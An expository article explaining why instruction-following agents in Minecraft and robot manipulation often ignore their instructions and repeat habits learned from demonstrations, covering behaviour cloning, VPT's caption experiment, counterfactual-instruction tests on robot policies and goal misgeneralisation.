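# Why Instruction-Following Agents in Games and Robotics Fall Back on Learned Habits

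## How an agent learns to act, and what following an instruction means

Instruction-following agents are programs that control a game character or a robot and take a written request, such as "chop wood" or "put the bowl in the drawer", as one of their inputs. Most learn from recordings of people playing video games or steering robot arms. A characteristic fault of this training is that an agent can be given a request it is able to carry out and still do whatever people in its recordings usually did at that point. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reported this fault in a Minecraft agent that often made a stone pickaxe when asked for a wooden one. Researchers have since measured it in other game agents and in robot arms.

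### Policy, imitation and instruction

An agent acts through its policy, a learned function (nowadays a neural network) that takes what the agent sees and returns a probability for each action it could take next. Researchers write this as π(a|o), where o is the observation, usually the latest camera images or screen frames, and a is an action. The agent typically draws an action from those probabilities, carries it out, takes in a new observation and repeats. In Minecraft, an action is a key press or a small mouse movement, and the agent that Baker and colleagues built chooses one 20 times a second.

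Behaviour cloning is the usual way to train a policy from recordings. For every recorded moment, the training program feeds the observation to the network and compares its output probabilities with the action the demonstrator took. The penalty, −log π(a|o), is small if the network gave that action a high probability and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty, and no part of the procedure uses a goal. Suppose that in one kind of situation 70% of players hit the tree in front of them and 30% walked on. The penalty is lowest when the network gives hitting a probability of 0.7 and walking on a probability of 0.3, so a perfect imitator reproduces the proportions in the data, including any bad play. *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020) loosely describes the outcome as the average of the demonstrated actions in each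 state.

A language model converts the instruction into numbers, which the network receives along with the image. The policy becomes π(a|o,ℓ), where ℓ is the instruction. *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the attraction of this approach: one agent can do many tasks if its user changes the goal. The training rule hardly changes. The network still predicts what the demonstrator did, but now from both the observation and the text that came with the recording, such as a task name the experimenters wrote or a remark a player made aloud. An agent's steerability is how much its behavior in the same situation changes when the instruction changes.

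Minecraft is a good game for studying steerability. It is among the most played games in the world, so there is plenty of video to learn from, and agents can use the mouse and keyboard as people do. The player sees a small part of a large, randomly generated world in first person, and the game sets no fixed goal. A player next to a tree might chop it, dig, hunt, build a house or walk away, and the screen will often look much the same whichever they intend.

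### Habit and instruction as probabilities

Take the instruction away and what remains is p(a|o), the probability of each action given the scene alone. This is the behavioural prior, or in plain speech the habit. An exact identity ties it to the instructed policy:

π(a|o,ℓ) = p(a|o) · p(ℓ|a,o) / p(ℓ|o)

The formula is Bayes' rule, and it holds for a policy that has learned its training data perfectly. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on a pretrained image-and-text model. The first factor is the habit. The second, p(ℓ|a,o), is how often recordings of this action in this scene came with this instruction. The divisor, p(ℓ|o), is how often recordings of this scene came with the instruction, whatever the action. An instruction therefore adjusts the habit rather than replacing it, by multiplying each habitual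 probability by a factor that is above 1 for actions the instruction accompanied more often than average and below 1 for those it accompanied less often.

An example with invented numbers shows how weak that factor can be. It treats crafting a tool as a single action, although a real agent needs a string of mouse movements. Suppose that in 1,000 recorded moments, a player had the materials for either a wooden or a stone pickaxe. In 900 of them the player made the stone one, which is the better tool, and in 100 the wooden one. The captions come from what players were saying, and a player may mention a wooden pickaxe just before making a stone one, for example because the wooden one has worn out. Suppose, then, that the caption "wooden pickaxe" accompanies 30% of the wooden crafts and 20% of the stone crafts.

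| Invented data | Stone | Wooden | Wooden as a share of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crafts | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Captioned "wooden pickaxe", loose labels (20% of stone, 30% of wooden) | 180 | 30 | 14% |
| Captioned "wooden pickaxe", precise labels (1% of stone, 90% of wooden) | 9 | 90 | 91% |

With the loose labels, a perfectly trained imitator given the instruction "wooden pickaxe" makes a wooden pickaxe 14% of the time (0.1 × 0.3 / 0.21). Without the instruction, the figure would be 10%, so the instruction has an effect, but too small a one for users to say the agent obeys it. With precise labels and the same habit, the figure is 91%. The result depends on the ratio between the two captioning rates. Because the imitator habitually makes nine stone pickaxes for every wooden one, the caption has to be more than nine times as common on wooden crafts as on stone ones before the wooden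 pickaxe becomes the likelier result. In the loose data it is only one and a half times as common, so an agent that always took its most probable action, instead of sampling from the probabilities, would make the stone pickaxe every time.

So an agent that disregards its instruction may be predicting its training data correctly. It is trained to predict what people did when these words were around, but the user wants it to do what would bring about the result. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between a prediction objective and a control objective. It studies hindsight relabelling, in which the training program labels recorded behaviour with whatever it went on to achieve and then trains a policy to imitate it. The resulting policy has the same form as the identity above, in that it pools the behaviour from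 all tasks into one habit, then reweights it by how well each action led to the requested outcome. The paper proves that this can leave an agent worse than the one that produced the recordings. In its simplest example, with two tasks and a single decision, the agent earned about 13% less reward. The paper argues that neither a more powerful network nor a larger dataset removes the problem, because it comes from the distributions themselves. The same applies to the pickaxe case, where more captions of the same quality would only bring the agent closer to 14%. A remedy has to change something else, such as the labels, the mix of behaviour in the recordings, the training objective, or the way the agent uses its probabilities when it acts. Classifier-free guidance, for example, changes how the agent uses its probabilities by exaggerating the difference the instruction makes.

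Precise labels don't help if the scene already reveals the task. Lian and colleagues point out that robot data often comes from an operator repeating one task in one setting, so a cabinet in view nearly always means "open the cabinet". Both p(ℓ|a,o) and p(ℓ|o) are then close to 1, as is their ratio, which makes the instructed policy nearly identical to the habit. Ignoring the text therefore barely increases the network's training loss. The same predictability also limits how much information actions can carry about instructions.

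Suppose a user asks that robot to do something else with the cabinet. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat this as typical, since a scene allows many tasks and demonstrators recorded only a few of them. If the new instruction never occurred in that scene, the identity gives zero divided by zero. The recordings then don't determine a right prediction, and the outcome depends on how the network generalises. In the pickaxe case, by contrast, the data did determine a prediction, which was mostly "stone".

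### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a robot is told to pick up the barbecue sauce but picks up the tomato sauce. It may be unable to grasp the barbecue sauce bottle. It may not understand the instruction, or may misunderstand it. Or it may be able to understand the instruction and grasp the bottle, but still repeat the motion it has learned to associate with this table. A success rate counts all three as the same failure, although more practice would help with the first, training on more varied wording with the second, and possibly neither with the third.

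When a robot completes a task under one phrasing but fails it under another, it can make the movements but has trouble with the words. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested OpenVLA, a robot policy built on a language model, on part of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The policy succeeded 85.6% of the time with the exact sentences from its training and 47.6% of the time with paraphrases. Further training on the same demonstrations with reworded instructions raised its success rate with paraphrases to 83.6%.

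Lack of skill is harder to isolate. Fang and colleagues do it by scoring each attempt twice, once for whether the gripper touched the requested object and once for whether the robot finished the task. On one group of tasks, the policy π0 touched the right object in 70.9% of attempts but finished in only 34.4%, so many of its failures came after it had reached the right object. They also record how often the robot performs the task it was trained on in that scene, because a robot acting out of habit competently performs the wrong task.

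*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern clearly. The researchers left LIBERO scenes unchanged but rewrote the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. Across four policies, between 86.5% and 98.3% of attempts went to the object from the original instruction, and at most 13% went to the one requested. In the two policies that the researchers examined internally, a simple classifier could identify the object named in the instruction almost perfectly from the network's activity. This rules out the most basic language failure, in which the new words have no effect on the network. But the network still may not have matched the name to the right object on the table, so the results don't fully separate failing to understand the instruction from failing to act on it.

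Fang and colleagues got around part of this difficulty by keeping the new instructions and removing the familiar object from the scene. Averaged over three policies, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and task completion rose from 20% to 40%. Neither the words nor the required grasp had changed, so the familiar object's presence must have caused a good part of the failures. The remaining failures may be due to skill or language, and a poor score will often include some of each.

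### Removing the instruction and changing it

Two kinds of test recur in this literature. One is the no-language test, which measures how much of an agent's performance remains when the instruction is removed. Researchers run this test in two ways that are easy to confuse.

One way to test whether language matters is to train a new policy that never receives any text. *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) made an early case for this test in agents that move through simulated buildings. In one benchmark, where the agent had to approach the object that a question referred to, the version without the question stopped 4.11 metres from the target on average and the full version 4.17 metres, so the question did not help. In another, where the target was a fridge, a microwave or a garbage can, success in familiar rooms was 77.7% with language and 35.6% without. *Room-Across-Room*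 (2020), a dataset of spoken-style route directions in several languages, used the same procedure and found that both language and vision contributed. Training without text shows how well a policy can do a task from the scene alone, but not whether a policy that had the text used it.

The other way is to blank out a trained policy's instruction at run time. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) did this to OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger descendant of OpenVLA, found its score on LIBERO's object tasks largely unchanged, and concluded that it behaved more like a policy with no language input. High performance with a blank instruction is good evidence that the policy did not need the words for those tasks. A drop is harder to interpret, because the training data may never have included an empty prompt. When Fang and colleagues blanked the instruction for π0 on the same object tasks, its success fell from 98.8% to 26.8%.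 The tasks do not require the words, since a different policy, which Lian and colleagues trained without language from the start, scored 99.6% on them. The blanking test therefore cannot show whether π0 had come to depend on text it could have done without or was disrupted by the blank itself.

Li and colleagues replaced the policy's instruction with one from another task in the same group, rather than leaving it blank. They kept the scene the same and still scored the policy on the original task. The replacement was fluent and familiar from training, so any success meant that the policy had not needed the correct instruction. By this measure, the instruction accounted for 2% of OpenVLA-OFT's success on the object tasks and 100% on a group of tasks where several goals share one scene. These shares are upper limits, since a wrong instruction can also mislead the policy. Whether this type of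 policy ignores language can therefore depend on the tasks.

A drop in success on the old task does not show that the agent took up the new one. To test that, the experimenter has to give a feasible new instruction and score whether the agent carries it out. A feasible instruction that differs from the one the agent was trained to expect in that scene is called a counterfactual instruction. Results from Jiang and colleagues show that a policy can be sensitive to its instruction without following it. When they replaced the instruction with an unrelated random sentence, the success of the policy π0.5 on the object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, so language clearly affected it. But when they named another object on the table, the policy still went for the old one 86.5% of the time.

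An agent can pass either test without understanding its instructions. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a language dataset in which the answer could be recovered only by combining two code words, one in each half of the input. A model given half the input did no better than chance, while a model given both halves could get everything right without understanding a sentence. A robot could pass similarly if it had memorised a spot on the table for each training instruction. It would fail when the text was removed and change its behaviour when the text changed, as would a robot that looked for the named object. The two robots would behave differently once somebody moved the object.

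## The Minecraft agent VPT: spoken commentary as instruction (2022)

OpenAI built VPT to find out whether a program could learn to act from ordinary internet video, much as language models learn from ordinary text. Language models train by predicting the next word, which the text already contains. As OpenAI explained in its announcement, behaviour cloning needs a record of the player's actions, but a Minecraft video shows only what happened, not which keys the player pressed or how the mouse moved.

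### From video to key presses

Baker and colleagues filled in the missing actions with a second network, called an inverse dynamics model. They paid contractors 20 dollars an hour to record themselves playing Minecraft, and trained the network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to identify the action behind each frame. This is easier than playing because the network has access to later frames as well as earlier ones. If the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left. A policy has only past frames and must predict the player's next action, which depends on the player's goals. On recordings kept out of training, the inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy.

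The team then searched the web for Minecraft videos, using phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners", and found about 270,000 hours. A classifier trained on 8,800 hand-labelled images removed footage with channel logos, a player's face in the corner or the wrong game mode, leaving about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled every frame with an action, and the team trained a policy to imitate those actions. This policy, called the "foundation model", has half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and took about nine days to train on 720 graphics processors.

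At each step the policy receives the current frame, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. An image-processing network turns the frame into a list of numbers. A transformer, the kind of network that language models use, combines this list with those of earlier frames and produces the action probabilities. The foundation model receives no instruction, so its behavior is pure habit, p(a|o). In a new Minecraft world it walked to trees, chopped logs, made them into planks and occasionally used the planks to make a crafting table. It also swam, hunted animals, picked flowers and took items from village chests. It was much less productive than the human contractors, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with their 5.44.

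Cloning can also exaggerate a habit, so that a network repeats common behaviour even more often than the people it imitates. Minecraft players press nothing in about 35% of frames, for instance while they wait or think, but early versions of the cloned policy often did nothing in more than 95%. The team had to delete idle frames from the training data.

### What the habit is good for

The project aimed to produce this habit because it gives reinforcement learning a starting point. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things, receives a numerical reward for good results, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned the reward. The method can only strengthen behavior the agent happens to try. In Minecraft, collecting a single log takes about 60 consecutive frames of holding down the attack button while facing a tree. An agent that decided by coin toss whether to press the button at each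 frame would succeed once in 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) attempts.

Baker and colleagues gave their agent ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe and rewarded it for each item along the way. An agent that started from a random network never learned to collect logs reliably. Another, which started from a VPT model with extra training on videos of the early game, learned to make an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collect diamonds in almost 20% and make a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players given the same goal obtained these items in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes.

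This success depended on a penalty for straying from the pretrained policy. Alongside the reward, the training program applied a loss of

ρ · KL(π₀, π)

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the pretrained policy, π is the policy in training and ρ sets how much the penalty counts. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows fastest when the new policy nearly rules out an action that the old one favoured. The penalty replaced a common bonus for acting at random. Where the agent had no reason yet to prefer one action to another, it therefore tended to do what a person might do.

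Without the penalty, the agent learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which the starting model could already get, and progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes. Baker and colleagues think the agent forgot its other skills. A network stores all its skills in the same parameters, so practice at chopping can overwrite the skills needed for tools or furnaces. The agent earns no reward for keeping those skills until it gets far enough to use them. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the team also used a lower learning rate in the run without the penalty. They lowered it to help that agent, which did not even learn to collect logs at the standard rate.

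Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, found the same pattern in NetHack, a dungeon game with many levels. Their starting policy, cloned from a rule-based bot, scored about 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Fine-tuning it with plain reinforcement learning made it worse. Adding a penalty of the same kind as VPT's raised the score to over 10,000. But the penalty failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of trap-filled rooms, where the pretrained policy had practised only in the later rooms. That policy had no useful habits in the early rooms, but the penalty still kept the new policy close to its behaviour there.

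So the penalty preserves bad habits along with good ones. Baker and colleagues found that with a high ρ the agent could not properly pursue the reward, and with a low ρ it forgot its skills. They started at 0.2 and reduced ρ slightly after each round of training, which would have brought it to about 0.03 by the end. The agent could then depart from human behaviour as far as the reward required. The experiment with instructions had no reward. The agent learned by imitation alone, so the text could override a habit only to the extent that it helped predict what players did.

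### Adding what the players said

Neither the foundation model nor the diamond-seeking agent takes instructions. Many players talk while they record, though, and sometimes say what they are about to do. The VPT paper gives the example "Let's go chop some trees to make a wooden axe". In an appendix, Baker and colleagues describe a preliminary experiment that used such speech as the instruction.

About 17,000 hours of their video came with closed captions. The team cut it into 30-second chunks and gave every frame in a chunk the same text, made up of all the captions from those 30 seconds plus the line before and the line after. At 20 frames a second, each text covered 600 frames. Around 95% of the captions lacked capitals and punctuation, so the team used a program to add them.

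An OpenAI embedding model then converted each text into a vector of 4,096 numbers, giving texts with similar meanings similar vectors. A small new network, with two hidden layers of 2,048 units each, converted this vector into the format of VPT's internal signals. The program added the result to the image signals just before the transformer, so the transformer received a single sum of image and text for each frame.

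The policy was a smaller version of VPT that the team had also used as the starting point for reinforcement learning. The paper lists its size as 220 million parameters in this appendix and about 248 million elsewhere. The team trained it on the captioned video for four epochs, or passes through the data.

In this set-up, the text is just another input for predicting the next key press, with nothing to mark it as a request. For most frames it can't have helped much, since a player who faces a half-chopped tree will almost certainly go on chopping, whatever the commentary is about. The chunks also pair some actions with words spoken later. If a player finishes a pickaxe five seconds into a chunk and talks about looking for sheep twenty seconds after that, the frames in which the player made the pickaxe are paired with text about sheep.

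### The seven sentences

To test the agent, the team wrote seven sentences in the style of a player's announcement. Each began with "I'm going to" and ended with "dig as far as possible", "collect dirt", "explore", "make a house", "collect seeds", "find water" or "chop wood". The agent played 1,000 five-minute episodes with each sentence. The team measured how far it travelled from its starting point and how many seeds, oak logs and blocks of dirt it gathered.

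| Measure | Sentences that raised it most | Side effects, with the team's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start | "explore", "find water" | "Collect seeds" also raised it, probably because seeds come from grass, which some regions lack |
| Wheat seeds | "collect seeds" | |
| Oak logs | "chop wood" | "Find water" lowered it, perhaps because no trees grow in water |
| Dirt | "collect dirt", "dig as far as possible" | "Collect seeds" and "chop wood" raised it slightly, probably because the agent aimed badly and hit the ground |

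All four measures changed in the intended direction. Only the sentence differed between the conditions, and with 1,000 episodes per sentence, chance is an unlikely explanation, so the text must have caused the differences. The agent was therefore steerable in the sense used so far.

It is less clear how well the agent can be steered. Five minutes of play contain 6,000 actions, so a slight change in many small decisions can add up to a clear difference in the total. Some of the sentences also describe things the agent would mostly do anyway. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) describes running around and exploring as close to VPT's default behaviour. Its own text-following agent, also built on VPT, collected 4.4 times as much wood as the commentary-trained agent in half the playing time.

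Other requests had no visible effect. Baker and colleagues could not steer the agent to gather flowers or hunt. They also watched videos of it playing when given the sentence "I'm going to make a house" and were not convinced that it took more steps towards making a house than it did with the other sentences.

The causes of these failures are hard to determine. The larger foundation model hunted and picked flowers without any prompting, so VPT's training did teach those skills to some extent. But a policy that sometimes kills an animal in an hour of play may be unable to do it on request within five minutes, and Baker and colleagues note that hunting is much more difficult than gathering dirt, wood or seeds. There may also have been no flowers nearby. The agent probably failed to build houses because it lacked the skill. Even after training a VPT model on about 420 hours of contractors building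 basic houses, OpenAI reported only occasional, rudimentary shelter construction.

### The crafting test

In another experiment, the agent did not have to find anything. The team gave it an open crafting window, various resources and a sentence such as "I'm going to craft a wooden axe". They could not show that the sentence had a significant effect on which items the agent made. Its choice seemed to depend more on what players would usually craft next with those resources. If the agent had the materials for a stone pickaxe and the team asked for a wooden one, it often made the stone one.

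The clearest evidence of habit in the paper is that the agent made a stone pickaxe when asked for a wooden one. It had the materials for a wooden pickaxe, which requires the same arrangement of three blocks above two sticks, with planks in place of cobblestone. Since the agent could drag cobblestone into the right squares of the crafting window, it could probably have done the same with planks. A failure to bring back flowers could have several causes, but making the usual tool when asked for an unusual one is the same sign of habit that Fang and colleagues looked for in robot arms.

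Baker and colleagues did not report checking whether the network could tell the text "wooden pickaxe" from "stone pickaxe". The success of "chop wood" shows only that something in that sentence sent the agent to the trees more often. If the two pickaxe requests were nearly alike after passing through the embedding and the small network, the agent would have fallen back on habit because it had no usable instruction.

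The size of the effect is uncertain too. Baker and colleagues give neither the number of crafting trials nor the share of each item, only that the agent "often" made the stone pickaxe. If the sentence had raised the share of wooden pickaxes from 10% to 14%, as in the invented example with loose captions, an experimenter would need about 1,000 trials with the sentence and 1,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The crafting result is therefore compatible with the sentence having no influence or a little, and either would be of little help to a user who wants a wooden pickaxe.

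### Why the words had so little hold

Baker and colleagues point to the order in which people play. The early game follows a fairly fixed route because each step depends on earlier ones. Players chop logs, make planks, sticks and a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine cobblestone, and then make a stone pickaxe. Mining cobblestone requires a pickaxe, so a player with the materials for a stone pickaxe has normally made a wooden one already and has little reason to make another. The crafting test called for a wooden pickaxe at the point where players had normally moved on to a stone one.

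A fixed order explains why the habit was strong, but not why the sentence had little effect, since precise enough captions can override even a nine-to-one habit. The sentence's effect also depends on the quality of the commentary, which research on other narrated videos suggests is poor. For *HowTo100M* (2019), a large collection of instructional videos with automatically transcribed speech, the researchers inspected 400 random clips. In 51% of them, the picture showed at least one object or action that the caption mentioned. *Video-Text Representation Learning via Differentiable Weak Temporal Alignment* (2022) adds that speech and picture in this collection are often out of step. Some narrators also never show a step because they have described it clearly enough in words.

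These are videos whose makers set out to explain what they are doing. Someone who plays Minecraft for an audience may tell jokes or thank subscribers. Baker and colleagues did not report how often their captions matched the action, but other researchers had to deal with mismatches in the same game. For *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023), a team paired Minecraft clips with their transcripts and used automatic filters to discard pairs in which the two had little to do with each other, leaving 640,000 pairs. An earlier dataset, which the team considered low in quality, had 13.8 million.

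The 30-second chunks would have compensated for some of the drift between speech and action, but a chunk can contain several actions and several topics, with no labels to show which belong together. The missing labels matter little for activities that fill a whole chunk, such as walking in search of water or digging, but much more for crafting, which takes a few seconds. This could explain why the sentences about travelling and gathering worked while the ones about crafting did not, although the team did not test it.

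The results for hunting and collecting flowers have a simpler explanation. Both activities are less common in the early game than collecting wood, dirt or seeds, so the network had fewer training examples of the behaviour and of the words paired with it.

The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed, because the team varied none of them. Shorter chunks or hand-written labels would have tested the effect of loose captions. A crafting window in which players choose two items about equally often would have tested whether the sentence could sway the agent's choice between them. Loose captions look like the best explanation for the pickaxes, and the fixed crafting order seems to have made the captions' looseness more harmful.

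Baker and colleagues called the agent somewhat steerable but said its steerability was "still too weak to be practically useful". They expected more research, data and training compute to improve it. More data could well help with the rare tasks, but crafting would probably need more precise captions as well. Lifshitz and colleagues later cited the appendix as evidence that the agent tended to ignore its instruction and act on its prior behaviour. That description fits the pickaxe results, but it overstates the problem, because the agent did collect more seeds when told to.

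### VPT without instructions

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examines how VPT behaves without instructions. It studies the version trained by reinforcement learning to make diamond pickaxes, whose habits came partly from human players and partly from the reward. This model plays very consistently. At the start of an episode it goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs and begins crafting a series of tools.

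With a tree right in front of it, the model often gives attacking a probability above 99.99%. By the identity in the previous section, an instruction would have to occur about 10,000 times as often with another action as with attacking to make that action likelier. The agent with captions started from a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so its probabilities may have been less extreme. Even so, an instruction probably has its best chance before the agent reaches the tree. When Jucys and colleagues gave the model two similar targets at equal distances, it was much less certain, with perhaps a 40% probability of turning left and 40% of turning right.

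They found a similar contrast inside the network. They recorded 15 seconds of play and, for each frame, switched off the 8,192 outputs of the transformer's attention heads one at a time. (Attention heads are the parts that draw information from earlier frames.) Switching off an output noticeably changed the probability of attacking only when the model was unsure whether to attack, not when the probability was already near 0% or 100%. This suggests that small influences on the network matter mainly when the model is undecided. It is only a hint about instructions, because an added sentence is a different kind of disturbance and may affect many outputs at once.

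The near-certain attack also depends very little on memory. The model's memory covers the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. Jucys and colleagues wiped it by showing the model 128 frames of plain red. Once the normal picture returned, the sight of the tree brought the probability of attacking back near 100% within a few frames, while the less certain probabilities for moving the camera took much longer to recover.

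The researchers also put the agent into unusual situations, and asked readers to treat the results as anecdotes, not as proof of any mechanism. In one, they gave the agent enough logs at the start of an episode to make a crafting table. It ran around for a bit, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the mouse, dropped them and went to look for trees to chop. This looks like habit, but it was rare. It happened on the first try, before the researchers had begun recording, and they had to run over 500 more episodes to see it again. In most of those episodes, the agent crafted with the logs and carried on.

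In another test, they gave the agent an iron pickaxe and placed it before a tree and a block of diamond ore. The ore was worth about 20 times as much reward as the tree. The agent went for the tree in the first episode and the ore in the second, so the first episode alone would have been weak evidence that habit overrides reward.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers replaced the trunk of a tree with a villager, one of the game's human-like characters. The villager wore brown clothes and stood under leaves and logs, with invisible blocks around it to stop it walking away. Image-recognition networks often rely on incidental features of an object, such as its usual surroundings, and the researchers wanted to see whether this would cause the agent to make a mistake. The agent went for this "villager-tree" most of the time, and in roughly 30% of episodes it punched the villager to death,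 which takes about 20 punches. It sometimes attacked villagers under leaves in ordinary villages too, but gave up because they quickly ran away.

At a rate of 30%, this is more than a chance observation, unlike the dropped logs. But Jucys and colleagues do not report how many episodes the rate is based on, and they studied only one trained network. They note that the same training with a different random starting point might produce an agent that treats the villager differently.

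As a simple fix, they also tried blocking any attack to which the model gave a probability below 99%. The agent then left the villager alone, chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe. But it then got stuck trying to dig through the grass, because the rule also blocked some attacks it needed.

### Goal misgeneralisation and ignored instructions

Jucys and colleagues describe the attacks on the villager as goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of failure. In one, they trained an agent on CoinRun, a game where the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going to the end earned just as much. When they moved the coin, the agent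 generally ignored it and skilfully made its way to the end. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure by how the agent behaves in a new situation. The agent must have the abilities needed for the intended goal but behave in a way that fits a different goal. The definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or desire it. If the agent gets stuck or acts at random, the paper classes that as a failure of capability.

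The villager is a debatable example. The agent may have mistaken the villager for a tree and treated it as it always treats trees, which is how Jucys and colleagues describe the error. Under a definition based on behaviour, such a mistake can still count if the agent's actions fit a goal such as "hit the brown thing under the leaves". But Shah and colleagues also wanted their examples to include a task that the agent performs almost optimally. An agent that usually approaches the villager, and kills it in 30% of episodes, meets that standard only loosely.

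Ignoring an instruction is different from goal misgeneralisation, although the two can overlap. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent is trained with correct feedback, then meets a new situation in which two goals that had always gone together require different actions. The crafting test does not depend on a new situation of this kind. Crafting windows containing wood and stone are common in Minecraft videos, and the recordings may well have favoured the stone pickaxe even when the captions mentioned a wooden one. If so, the agent generalised correctly from what it had learned, and the problem was the prediction objective. Robots that receive a new instruction in a familiar scene are closer to goal misgeneralisation. In their training, following the instruction and repeating the scene's usual task led to the same movements, much as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level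 led to the same reward.

An agent can also respond to its instruction but apply it to the wrong thing. This may have happened when Jucys and colleagues briefly tried STEVE-1, which Lifshitz and colleagues built on VPT, in a village. Told to "chop trees", it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it, perhaps applying the instruction to the wrong kind of wood. But Jucys and colleagues reported no comparison without the command, so the behavior could also have been VPT's habit of hitting whatever looks like a tree.

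## Two goals in the same meadow: when the scene does not reveal the task (2023)

Cai and colleagues varied the scenes in which their agent received its instructions, which the VPT team had not done. They trained Minecraft agents on two tasks, collecting logs and hunting sheep, and gave the current goal to the agent as an input. In one version, both tasks took place on a grassy plain with trees and animals. In the other, the agent collected logs on the grassy plain but started on a snowy plain when its goal was to hunt sheep. The agent that learned both tasks in a single landscape did significantly worse.

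The tasks were about equally hard in the two versions, because the agent always has to find its target, walk up to it and hit it, and the two kinds of plain have very similar terrain. The versions differ in how much the agent needs its goal input. With two landscapes, a policy can ignore the goal and do just as well by going for sheep when there is snow and for trees when there is grass. On the shared plain, an agent that sees a tree on the left and a sheep on the right has to go left or right depending on the goal.

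By Bayes' rule, a goal that the snow already reveals does not change the habitual action probabilities, as with the robot and its cabinet. On the shared plain, if the two goals are equally common, the sheep goal doubles the probability of an action that occurs only during sheep hunting, and the log goal reduces it to zero.

So the better score with two landscapes is not evidence that the agent followed its goal. A counterfactual instruction, such as asking for logs on the snowy plain, would have tested that, but Cai and colleagues do not report one. Some of the gap could also come from differences other than colour, such as how many trees or other animals each landscape contains.

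### Accurate labels that the network hardly used

Cai and colleagues let VPT, which had no goal, play in each landscape, rather than paying people to play. They kept the episodes in which it happened to achieve a goal on their list, labelled each episode with that goal, and ended the recording when VPT achieved it. This is hindsight relabelling, and it gives much more reliable labels than a player's commentary does, because an episode is labelled "sheep" only if the agent did kill a sheep.

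For their main experiments they set up three groups of tasks, about 20 different tasks in all. Plains had four goals: oak wood, sheep, cows and pigs. Forest had 13, including dirt, sand, leaves and two kinds of flower. Flat, a levelled world full of wandering animals, had only hunting tasks. (The paper lists 11 animals for it but elsewhere counts nine tasks.)

They scored the agents on success rate and precision. Success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent completed the requested task. Precision is the number of times it completed the requested task divided by the number of times it completed any task on the list. An agent that cuts down trees and kills everything in sight may have a good success rate but will have poor precision.

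Precision also has a baseline that is the same for any agent that ignores its goal, whatever its habits. Suppose half of what such an agent completes is wood, 20% sheep, 20% cows and 10% pigs. Its precision is then 50% when the goal is wood, 20% when it is sheep, and so on. These shares always add up to 100%, so the average over four goals is 25%. With 13 goals it is about 8%.

A standard image network trained on all four Plains goals had a success rate of 25% and a precision of 23%, as one would expect from an agent that ignored its goal. Cai and colleagues also trained a version of their own improved agent without any goal input, which had a success rate of 25% and a precision of 26%. This agent obtained wood in 44% of episodes, probably because trees are more common than animals. It killed sheep or cows in about 24% and pigs in 11%.

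The standard network could learn the skills separately, succeeding in 45% to 48% of episodes when Cai and colleagues trained it on wood, cows and sheep one at a time. Image networks taken from VPT and from MineCLIP, a model that matches Minecraft video with text, were no better than the standard one at handling several goals.

### Why the goal had so little influence

Cai and colleagues blame similar-looking scenes combined with the way the goal enters the network. To show the similarity, they plotted recorded moments from Minecraft and from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, so that similar moments lay close together. The Meta-World moments clustered by task, while Minecraft moments from different tasks were mixed.

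The usual design computes a list of image features and then appends the goal vector to it, a step called concatenation. The layers that process the image therefore have no access to the goal, and produce the same features whether the agent is after sheep or wood. Only later layers can relate the goal to the image features.

The network has to learn that the goal's effect depends on the picture. Suppose it only added a score for the picture to a score for the goal, and turned left if the total was positive. With a sheep on the left and a tree on the right, the total must be positive for "sheep" and negative for "wood". With the tree and the sheep swapped, the signs must be reversed. No set of scores can do this, because the two totals that should be positive have the same sum as the two that should be negative. Layers after the concatenation can learn the dependence in principle, but Cai and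 colleagues found that concatenation worked poorly even with a moderate number of tasks. So did bilinear layers, which multiply image features by goal features. This suggests that where the goal enters the network matters, as well as how it is combined with the image features.

Behaviour cloning also does little to teach the network the connection, since the picture alone is enough to predict most actions, as it was with VPT's captions. Information theory limits how much the goal can help a policy that remembers the whole episode. With two equally common goals, knowing the goal can reduce the total training penalty for a recording by at most log 2, or about 0.69, on average, and that total may cover hundreds of actions. A network can therefore imitate well while barely using its goal.

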